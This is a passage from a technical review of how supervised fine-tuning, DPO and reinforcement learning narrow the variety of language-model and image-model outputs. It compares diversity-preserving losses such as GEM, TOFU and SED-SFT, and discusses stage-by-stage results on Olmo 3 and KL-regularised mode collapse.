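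The goblin test imitates a real case. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. By these figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as responses without that personality, yet a third of the mentions came from outside it.

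ChatGPT's goblin habit came from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its answers, rather than from a narrow dataset. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* presents it as an example of models generalising a reward to unrelated situations. Supervised fine-tuning may have helped the habit spread. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company explains that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

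Some changes on unrelated prompts don't come from the dataset's style. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model on neutral datasets, designed to teach no particular trait. The model's measured traits still shifted, by about half as much as a trait typically shifts when the dataset targets a different trait. A study that compares a tuned model with its base model, but not with a copy tuned on neutral data, will therefore tend to overstate the influence of the dataset's style.

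### Forgetting and diversity on the same models

Most tests for forgetting can't detect a loss of diversity. The mark on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model scores highest. A model that gives four options probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% therefore gets the same mark as one that gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The collision probability, which is the chance that two independently sampled answers match, is 0.28 for the first model and 0.94 for the second. Diversity scores can't detect forgetting, because a model that has forgotten the right answer can still produce many different wrong ones.

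The loss on general text is more informative than accuracy because it depends on the probability of every token in the text. It rises when a model gives too little probability to reasonable continuations, but also when it spreads probability over nonsense, so an increase could mean that the model has become too narrow or too varied. Forgetting is also usually measured on prompts outside the fine-tuning domain, while diversity is measured on prompts inside it.

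Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting and output variety in the same models. Full fine-tuning on code caused the most forgetting and the greatest loss of variety. To measure variety, they generated 50 programs for each HumanEval problem and counted the unique ones. The base model produced the most unique programs, followed by the LoRA model and then the fully fine-tuned one. The order was the same for programs that passed the tests and for those that failed.

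Biderman and colleagues call their count of different programs a coarse proxy, because it treats two programs as different even if they differ only in formatting. They also did not compare the count with the target distribution, so some of the lost diversity may be narrowing that fine-tuning was meant to produce.

A second result from the same models raises doubts about how useful the extra variety was. The team calculated the chance that at least one of k programs solves a problem, for k up to 256, using a higher temperature than in the main test to make the programs vary more. After four passes through the data, full fine-tuning was ahead of LoRA at rank 256 for k below 64, and beyond that the two were equal. If LoRA's additional programs had included many more working approaches, it should have overtaken full fine-tuning at large k.

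Forgetting and loss of diversity could occur together without one causing the other, because both could result from the model moving away from its base. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. A model that stays closer to its base will tend to keep more of the base model's knowledge and variety, including variety that the target distribution lacks. If this explains the link, a method that preserves general knowledge but lets the model's answers in the domain move away from the base model's would not necessarily keep those answers varied. Replay may be such a method, because it trains the model on general text and not on the domain's prompts. Neither Bethune and colleagues nor Kotha and Liang measured replay's effect on the variety of a model's answers.

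## Training losses designed to keep language models varied

Replay and weight penalties mainly protect what a model can do outside the fine-tuning domain. To keep its answers varied inside the domain, several groups have changed the loss on the fine-tuning examples. They attribute part of the narrowing to cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the response in the training data. Their losses produce more varied text than ordinary SFT. However, Skobelev and colleagues found that ordinary SFT can also bring a model's variety to the right level if there are enough data, so it isn't obvious that cross-entropy needs correcting.

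### How one example affects the alternatives

Suppose a base model has to continue the phrase "a chair made of", and gives "oak" a probability of 50%, "pine" 40% and "soup" 10%. The fine-tuning example continues with "oak". The target q for this position is one-hot, meaning that it is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. The model computes its probabilities p from a score for each token, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of token j is

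pⱼ − qⱼ

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a step size of 1, the score of "oak" rises by 0.5, while "pine" falls by 0.4 and "soup" by 0.1. The new probabilities are 69.7%, 22.7% and 7.6%. "Pine" loses nearly half its probability and "soup" only about a quarter, although "pine" is a sensible answer and nothing in the example suggests it is wrong. Cross-entropy lowers the score of "pine" the most because "pine" was the most likely alternative.

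The gradient reaches zero only when "oak" has a probability of 100%. If the same context appeared many times, with "oak" in 70% of cases and "pine" in 30%, the gradients would cancel out when the model's probabilities matched those percentages. But long responses rarely repeat a context exactly, so most positions have a single example. Other words then keep a meaningful probability only if training stops early or similar examples support them.

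### GEM

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a loss called GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation:

L(GEM) = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ + Σ p̃ᵢ log pᵢ, where p̃ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/β) / Σ pⱼ^(1/β)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second counteracts it by lowering the scores of tokens that are already likely. The distribution p̃ is the model's own distribution, sharpened with a temperature β between 0 and 1. Training treats p̃ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

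In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko proved in May 2026 that GEM is a familiar loss in disguise. The derivative of log pᵢ with respect to the score of token j is 1 − pⱼ when i = j and −pⱼ otherwise. Because p̃ and q both add up to 1, the pⱼ parts cancel, and the gradient of GEM is

p̃ⱼ − qⱼ

This is also the gradient of −β Σ qᵢ log p̃ᵢ, which is cross-entropy at temperature β. GEM therefore fits the model to the data at a low temperature, and users run it at the normal temperature of 1, where its probabilities are flatter.

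In the chair example with β = 0.5, p̃ is 59.5% for "oak", 38.1% for "pine" and 2.4% for "soup". GEM lowers the score of "pine" almost as much as cross-entropy does (0.38 against 0.40), but it lowers the score of "soup" much less (0.02 against 0.10). The benefit to "pine" comes later, when "oak" has reached 80%, "pine" is at 15% and "soup" is at 5%. Cross-entropy then still raises the score of "oak" by 0.20 per step, while GEM raises it by only 0.04.

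If training reached the minimum of the loss, p̃ would equal q, so p would be proportional to q^β. When q is one-hot, the target still has a probability of 100% at this minimum, so in a context with a single example, GEM preserves alternatives only by approaching the minimum more slowly. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning normally makes too few updates to reach the minimum.

### Focal loss, TOFU and SED-SFT

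Computer-vision researchers introduced focal loss in 2017 for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. If p is the probability of the observed token, the loss is

L(focal) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

The factor (1 − p)^γ is close to 1 when the model finds the observed token unlikely and close to 0 when it is already confident. With one-hot targets, focal loss multiplies every cross-entropy update by

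g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

At γ = 3, this multiplier is 1.29 for a token with a probability of 10%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Rare wording in the dataset therefore gets more weight, and training on a token almost stops once the model predicts it confidently.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (tempered focal), combines the two ideas. They use GEM to reduce forgetting of the base model's alternatives and the focal multiplier to keep the model from neglecting rare patterns in the new data:

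L(TOFU) = −g(p) · β · log p̃

Here p̃ is the sharpened probability of the observed token. Training treats g(p) as a constant, so the update is the GEM update multiplied by g(p). The method computes g from p rather than p̃. Sharpening makes improbable tokens even less probable, so using p̃ would give very improbable tokens too much weight.

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, argue that a loss should encourage variety only where a response can reasonably branch. A solution to a maths problem can start in several ways, but after "5 × 3 =" an alternative is just an error. Their method, selectively encouraging diversity in SFT, adds a term to the cross-entropy at each position:

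L(SED-SFT) = −log p + M · (p − ½)²

The added term pulls the observed token's probability towards one half. The mask M applies it only where the model's two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold. In the best-performing setting, the mask selects the 30% of positions where the model is least certain.

Differentiating the loss shows that, where the mask is on, the update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by (1 − p)(1 + 2p). This multiplier is positive until p reaches 1, so the added term doesn't move the minimum. It strengthens the update by at most an eighth when p is below ½ and weakens it when p is above ½, which slows the approach to p = 1.

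The table shows the push on the observed token's score when one other token has all the remaining probability, with β = 0.8 and γ = 3.

| Probability of the observed token | Cross-entropy | GEM | SED-SFT, mask on | Focal loss | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

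Focal loss and SED-SFT change only the size of each update, so "pine" still loses more probability than "soup". GEM and TOFU also change how much probability each alternative loses relative to the others.

### Variety and quality after instruction tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the losses on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for one pass through Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-generated instructions and responses. LoRA itself limits how much fine-tuning changes a model. They also tested λ-PR, a loss from *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025). λ-PR reweights the training tokens so that the model covers more of the target distribution.

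Each model gave ten answers of up to 64 tokens to each of 129 short requests and wrote ten endings for each of 100 stories. Self-BLEU measures word overlap between answers, so a lower score means more varied answers. A language model scored quality from 0 to 5. The last column comes from NoveltyBench, whose classifier counts how many of ten answers differ in substance. All figures are averages over the six models.

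| Loss | Requests: Self-BLEU | Requests: quality | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.1 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 3.4 | not reported |
| Cross-entropy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 23.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Focal loss | 27.8 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| λ-PR | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 9.4 |

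TOFU removed most of the increase in word overlap that cross-entropy caused, but lowered quality by about 0.2 points. The losses ranked in the same order after training on UltraFeedback, another broad instruction set. When three of the models wrote answers of up to 512 tokens, TOFU's were still more varied than those from cross-entropy, focal loss or GEM. TOFU's lead over GEM is much smaller when measured by the number of distinct answers than by Self-BLEU, so much of that lead may reflect differences in wording.

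In sample answers from one model, the version trained with cross-entropy responded to ten requests for a funny joke by telling the same joke about a chicken at a séance four times and the same joke about atoms three times. The TOFU version told more distinct jokes, but some don't work, including a séance joke whose punchline ends in "the ouff-side".

Factual accuracy hardly changed. The average score on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 69.7% with cross-entropy and 69.8% with TOFU. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the scores were 57.1% and 56.8%. But these tests used only each model's most likely answer, so they don't show whether TOFU makes randomly sampled answers less accurate.

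### Gains after reinforcement learning

Variety can be useful even when users only want correct answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successful attempts, and it can teach the model little if all the attempts are alike. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 20,000 maths examples, then applied reinforcement learning on 2,069 problems, chosen because a model both succeeded and failed on them in eight attempts. Their comparison includes DFT, which weights each token by the model's confidence in it and so favours tokens that are already likely.

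The table gives average scores on eight maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. The Self-BLEU scores are for the fine-tuned Llama model on competition problems.

| Loss | Self-BLEU | Llama-3.2-3B: before → after | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3 → 35.7 | 43.3 → 56.0 |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4 → 31.0 | 54.2 → 55.4 |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6 → 32.7 | 40.9 → 55.5 |
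| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0 → 37.7 | 42.3 → 57.2 |

After reinforcement learning, SED-SFT scored 2.06 points above cross-entropy on Llama and 1.20 above on Qwen, although it had started slightly below on both. DFT had the least varied output and the best scores before reinforcement learning, but it improved least and finished last. GEM complicates the explanation, because it produced more varied output than cross-entropy but finished lower on both models. GEM may have finished lower because some of that variety was in places where only one token is correct. SED-SFT also did worse without its mask, finishing at 35.1 on Llama and 56.6 on Qwen.

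The gains are fragile. The Llama result is for the best of six mask settings, chosen on the same eight benchmarks used to report the result. Two settings scored below cross-entropy, and two others beat it by less than 0.1 points. More than half of the 2.06-point gain came from two benchmarks, and the comparison has no error margins.

### Compared with raising the temperature

Raising the temperature of a model trained with cross-entropy is simpler than changing the loss to GEM, and can give the same probabilities when both losses are fully minimised. For example, a model that minimises GEM with β = 0.8 has exactly the probabilities of a model that minimises cross-entropy and is run at a temperature of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Any advantage of GEM must therefore come from the path training takes before it reaches the minimum.

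A higher temperature can damage the output because, at most positions, the vocabulary contains far more senseless tokens than sensible ones. Suppose a model splits 99% of its probability equally among ten sensible tokens and spreads the other 1% over 50,000 senseless ones. At a temperature of 1.25, the senseless tokens together receive 12%. GEM starts from the base model at its normal temperature and lowers the scores of unobserved tokens, so a short training run need not raise the senseless tokens' total probability.

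Verine and colleagues analyse precision, the share of outputs that are plausible under the target, and recall, the share of the target that the model covers. In a simplified model of text, they prove that recall eventually falls as the temperature rises, often after an initial increase. They recommend training for coverage and then lowering the temperature to restore precision. In their experiments, this gave a substantially better trade-off between precision and recall than training with cross-entropy and adjusting the temperature. This suggests that λ-PR's poor quality in the instruction tests may be partly due to the sampling temperature, which Klypa and Cherednichenko set to 1 for every model.

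The unlikely tokens include both sensible and senseless ones, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that language models don't reliably rank the sensible ones higher. Flattening the probabilities therefore makes both kinds more likely.

The tests of TOFU don't show whether it works better than sampling a cross-entropy model at a higher temperature, because they include no cross-entropy model run above 1. In the maths tests, Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled cross-entropy models at 1.0 but GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, because the GEM and TOFU results varied too much between runs at 1.0. With 16 attempts per problem on GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 88.0% of problems at least once after TOFU and 81.7% after cross-entropy. However, its average success rate per attempt was lower with TOFU, at 46.8% compared with 60.1%.

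Temperature may also explain why the two groups disagree about GEM. At 0.3, GEM usually matched or exceeded cross-entropy's average success rate in maths. Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.7 or 1.0, where a deliberately flattened model makes more mistakes, and GEM scored lower. A fair comparison would test each loss over a range of temperatures and plot variety against quality.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning need correcting?

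The papers that introduce these losses compare a model's variety with that of the base model or of a model trained with cross-entropy. Skobelev and colleagues, who contrast their results with GEM, SED-SFT and TOFU, compare it with the variety of the target population. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the furniture example, the base model draws four effective styles and the catalogue contains 1.9, so a fine-tuned model that draws three would be less varied than the base model but more varied than the catalogue.

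| Model | Shares of the four styles | Effective number of styles | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, at its minimum on the full target | 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| GEM with β = 0.8, at its minimum on the full target | 61 / 13 / 13 / 13 | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Tuned model that has narrowed too far | 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| The same model at a temperature of 1.25 | 76 / 8 / 8 / 8 | 1.7 | 1.15 |

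The model trained with cross-entropy has lost half the base model's variety, and the one trained with GEM has lost less. But the cross-entropy model matches the catalogue exactly, while the GEM model produces the minor styles too often. If a model has narrowed too far, flattening its probabilities brings it closer to the catalogue. A loss that always adds variety would make an over-dispersed model worse, and some of the models that Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned were over-dispersed at the start.

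The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show how often cross-entropy narrows a model too much in practice. Even with one-letter answers, the survey experiments needed roughly 3,000 examples before variety settled near the target. Alpaca normally has one response per instruction, so nobody can calculate R for it directly. The rise in Self-BLEU from 16 to 44 could be mostly intended narrowing, since the base models' answers also scored lower on quality. Training on survey samples of different sizes with both cross-entropy and TOFU would test this. TOFU should come closer to the target when samples are small and the model is too narrow, and cross-entropy should come closer when samples are large.

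Such a test also can't resolve disagreements about how much variety to aim for. Someone simulating survey respondents wants R to be 1, but someone preparing a model for reinforcement learning may want more variety than the training examples contain, because reinforcement learning will discard what doesn't work.

### What changes with a narrow dataset

None of these experiments used a dataset of a few hundred texts in one style. Alpaca and UltraFeedback cover many kinds of task, and the maths sets, though narrower in subject, still contain tens of thousands of examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko also made only a single pass over their data, whereas training on a small dataset tends to involve many passes.

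Repeated passes over the data should make the choice of loss matter more. If each update moves the scores in proportion to the push, raising the observed token's probability from 50% to 99% in the two-token case from the table of pushes takes about 2.5 times as much training with GEM as with cross-entropy, 17 times as much with SED-SFT's term and 60,000 times as much with focal loss. After many passes, GEM could end up nearly as narrow as cross-entropy, while focal loss and TOFU would in effect stop short of full confidence. These ratios are only a rough guide because real optimisers rescale their updates.

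A loss that stops raising a token's probability once it reaches, say, 90% could also weaken specialisation. If a company's replies always open with the same greeting, the model should use it nearly every time, but a model trained with this loss would leave it out of some replies. Focal loss and TOFU give extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. In a small dataset, these may be the distinctive features of the style, but they may equally be misspellings or names that appear in only one text. The published tests measured general quality and variety, but not how closely outputs matched a particular style or how often they copied the training examples.

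## Released language models compared stage by stage

Most chatbots go through several kinds of training in sequence. Some developers publish a model's weights after each stage, which lets researchers see at which stage its outputs lose variety. These comparisons cover real, large-scale training, but they are weaker evidence about causes than experiments on training losses, which change one thing at a time, because the stages differ in both data and method.

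### Two lines of training from one base model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models with public weights and training data. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of its 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, for about 500 prompts in most tasks. Two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages:

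- SFT on more than two million example responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 200,000 to 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. Six other versions, called RL-Zero, skip the first two stages. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, measured by the average embedding distance between answers.

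| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of its diversity during SFT and little afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38% during SFT and another 23 percentage points during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that DPO had less effect on the Think line because SFT had left it little diversity to lose.

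The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. It uses the same embeddings as the average distance, so it isn't independent confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. They found that the lower setting reduced the base model's diversity by only 11%, which can't account for the losses in the table, but they didn't repeat this check on the tuned models.

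### Better stories, but fewer kinds

On the story-writing task, the base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 effective outputs, compared with about 2.6 for each of the final models. A language model judge still rated the final models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge rated their stories better than the base model's only about half the time.

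The judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a model for producing much the same story for every user. A single reader may be better off with the tuned model, even if a group of readers would notice the repetition.

Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, to test whether reasoning first made their answers alike. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school-level word problems and by 32 on the HumanEval programming test. Diversity stayed low on most tasks, which suggests that training had narrowed the answers themselves.

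The paper's figures show diversity recovering on summaries, although the paper says it did not recover on any task. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's average distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 when it didn't reason first, close to the base model's 0.353. Its summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring only 13% of them to a reference summary, compared with 38% when the model reasoned first. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore consist of bad summaries.

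### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. To separate this out, Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance among correct outputs alone. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the fall in distance among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs only | Share of the fall that remains |
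|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python tasks (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

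Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from programs that didn't work, while most of the variety lost on IFEval came from acceptable answers. The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares from acceptable answers for IFEval (83%) and mathematics (57% to 64%). Its 38% figure for MBPP doesn't match the published distances and may be the share from wrong answers instead.

The base model's correct answers also come disproportionately from easy problems, so the comparison uses somewhat different questions for each model. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts.

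A model that loses variety among its correct answers gains less from majority voting, in which a program samples many answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems make a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

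### Was narrow data responsible?

Karouzos and colleagues link the Think line's steep loss of diversity to its two teachers, whose responses they believe resemble each other. This is plausible, because training on uniform examples should produce uniform answers. If so, much of the loss would be intended. But they do not report how varied the teachers' responses to the same prompt were, so readers cannot tell from the comparison whether the model became narrower than its target.

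The comparison also can't isolate the effect of narrow data, because neither dataset was small and the two differed in more than the number of sources. The Instruct data left out written reasoning and added examples of calling external software. Its responses also came from different teachers, whose outputs may be more or less varied for reasons unrelated to the number of teachers.

The starting points also differed. Instruct-SFT training began with the weights of the Think model after SFT, so the 38% loss is the combined result of both datasets. The Instruct data raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. This resembles the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, in which ordinary SFT made overly narrow models more varied. These figures don't show what the Instruct data would have done if applied directly to the base model.

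Results on individual tasks weaken the explanation. The paper says the Think line lost more at SFT on all 15 tasks, but its detailed results contradict this.

| Task | Loss after Think SFT | Loss after Instruct SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 66% | 8% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 60% | 9% |
| Algebra | 63% | 10% |
| Stories | 56% | 49% |
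| Python functions (HumanEval) | 73% | 73% |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 45% | 51% |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | 52% | 61% |

The Instruct line's largest advantages in variety were on questions that usually have one right answer. It kept only slightly more variety in stories and lost more variety on real users' requests. This suggests that the number of sources was not the main cause, because if it were, a broader dataset should help most where many different answers are acceptable.

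Differences in accuracy explain only part of the gap. After SFT, the Think model solved 76% of the algebra problems and the Instruct model 56%, so the Instruct model had more wrong answers, which added variety. But the Think model's correct answers were also more alike, with an average distance of 0.051 compared with 0.110 for the Instruct model.

A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of the same base model on the same prompts, with equal numbers of responses from one, two or ten teachers. Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work. Their advice to use several teachers when variety matters is reasonable, but their results don't show how much it would help.

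### Story writing in five models

An earlier comparison, *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), attributed the loss of diversity to a different stage. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. The prompts were 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, each with at least 50 human-written stories. Every model wrote 50 stories per idea, up to 500 tokens long.

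Base models often fail to write a story when asked for one, so the researchers began each output with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story. This helped the base models produce stories, but the varied openings also added some variety to every model's output, which may have hidden part of the difference between the models.

Instruction tuning reduced diversity in wording and in embeddings in all five models. Measured against the human stories, the tuned models had lower recall (coverage) and higher precision (realism). Most of the tuned models were even less diverse when prompted in the chat format from their training than when given plain text to continue.

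Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested OLMo and OLMo 2 after each stage. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, DPO more so, and the final reinforcement learning stage in OLMo 2 changed it little. In Olmo 3's stories, by contrast, SFT accounted for 49 to 56 points of the loss and DPO for only 6 to 9. The model families differ in their training data, and the two studies used different prompts and measures, so neither result shows that one stage is generally responsible for the loss.

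### Borrowing variety from the base model

Peeperkorn and colleagues also proposed conformative decoding, which uses the base model to make a tuned model's output more varied without further training. At each step, the program keeps only the tuned model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of its probability. It then scores each remaining token by

γ · log p(tuned) + (1 − γ) · log p(base)

and turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose a tuned model continues "a chair made of" with "oak" 90% of the time, "pine" 8% and "soup" 2%, while the base model's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. "Oak" and "pine" together exceed 95%, so the program discards "soup". With γ = 0.5, the new probabilities are 79% for "oak" and 21% for "pine".

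The base model therefore makes "pine" more common without bringing back "soup". But if the tuned model had given "oak" 97%, the program would have discarded "pine" too, and the base model could not have restored it. The method can rebalance only the words to which the tuned model still gives a reasonable probability.

Conformative decoding significantly increased diversity within prompts for four of the five models, and precision did not fall, though Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest. The exception was Llama 3.1, which had lost the least diversity in tuning and whose wording became less varied with conformative decoding. They tested only γ = 0.5 and say that a higher γ would increase diversity, but γ is the weight of the tuned model in the formula, so a lower value should increase it instead.

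The method requires running two models at once, and the experiment did not compare it with raising the temperature. The method could be useful after narrow fine-tuning, when the developer usually still has the base model, but the study did not test that case.

### How rewards can remove variety

Preference and reward training can make a model repetitive even when no narrow dataset is involved. In reinforcement learning, a reward R(y) scores each response y that the model generates. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π is the trained model and π₀ the base model, training tries to maximise

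average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the model that maximises this objective exactly. For any two responses, its probabilities satisfy

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β]

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two stories, and their rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes the first story 2.7 times as often as the second. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it writes the first more than 10⁴³ times as often. The model then almost never writes the second story, although it is nearly as good, and better training would bring the model closer to this outcome.

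If two responses have the same reward, as two correct solutions to a maths problem normally do, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. A model that used one method nine times as often as another would still do so after training. Ideal training would therefore remove wrong answers without making the right ones less varied, so this formula alone can't explain why right answers also become more alike.

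*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for the loss of variety under rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. A real network may be unable to match the ideal distribution, so training has to settle for an imperfect alternative. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

For example, suppose a varied model is right 99% of the time, while another always gives one kind of answer and is right 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.001, the extra 0.009 in average reward is worth 9 units of KL divergence. Even a model that always gave a single response which the base model produces once in 3,000 attempts would have a divergence of only 8, so the objective would favour the repetitive model.

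Diversity doesn't have to collapse without the KL penalty. Every mixture of equally rewarded answers is then equally good under the objective, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The Think line had no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning stage, and its diversity rose slightly. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, though most of them learned little: they solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, and the base model solved 56%.

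GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead of strengthening the penalty. Their method picks one good response z as a reference and gives every response y above a quality threshold the reward

R(z) + β · [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The method gives a larger bonus to good responses that the base model rarely produces. In the ideal solution, the bonus exactly cancels the base model's bias, so all good responses become equally likely. The method reportedly improved both diversity and quality when used to train language models.

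### The same effect in image generators

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, show how large the effect can be in image generation. They derive the same ideal solution, but point out that during training the KL penalty acts only on images the model still generates, so once a kind of image disappears, nothing in the training signal brings it back.

The paper introducing DRIFT trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 using rewards from PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The standard method, GRPO, compares each picture's reward with those of other pictures generated from the same prompt. DRIFT trains on groups of similar pictures, adds random noise to the prompts and rewards pictures that differ from others in their group.

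| Model | Reward (0–1) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.27 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 44.9 |

GRPO more than halved the effective number of different pictures (the Vendi score), and adding the KL penalty restored only a small part of the lost diversity. DRIFT had a much higher reward, but its Vendi score was barely above that of GRPO with the penalty. Its advantage was larger on DreamSim distance (0.57 against 0.42), although DRIFT used that measure in training. None of these scores shows how varied the pictures should have been.

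### Why a repetitive chatbot says little about narrow fine-tuning

A narrow dataset is only one possible reason for a deployed chatbot to keep telling the same joke. The chatbot has probably also gone through preference and reward training, and its operator may have added standing instructions or chosen a low temperature. Olmo 3's Instruct line lost two-thirds of its diversity without any fine-tuning on a small dataset. Repetition is common with or without narrow fine-tuning, so it reveals little about the cause.

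Comparing the same model immediately before and after narrow fine-tuning, with the same prompts and sampling settings, would give stronger evidence. The starting point matters because many developers fine-tune a finished chatbot instead of the original pre-trained model. Suppose the chatbot's stories had already fallen from 6.9 effective outputs to 2.6, and narrow fine-tuning reduced them to 2.4. A comparison with the pre-trained model would show a loss of 4.5, but the narrow dataset would account for only 0.2 of it.

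## Reports from design, writing, music and chemistry

People who fine-tune a model for practical work seldom make such a before-and-after comparison. They usually judge whether the outputs look, read or sound right, and only some measure how much the outputs vary. Their reports are therefore weak evidence of how much diversity fine-tuning removes. They are more useful for showing which settings people choose and how much variety they want, which is sometimes very little.

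### When users want narrow output

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,449 images of 82 objects from the tomb of a Ming dynasty prince for *A Fine-Grained Image Dataset of Gold and Silver Artifacts*. They trained LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, then generated a picture of every object with eight random seeds per model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored highest on SSIM, which measures how closely the structure of two pictures matches, and its scores varied least between seeds. Consistent shapes suit a museum that wants pictures of its own objects, but a jeweller looking for new designs in the Ming style might find the same model too repetitive.

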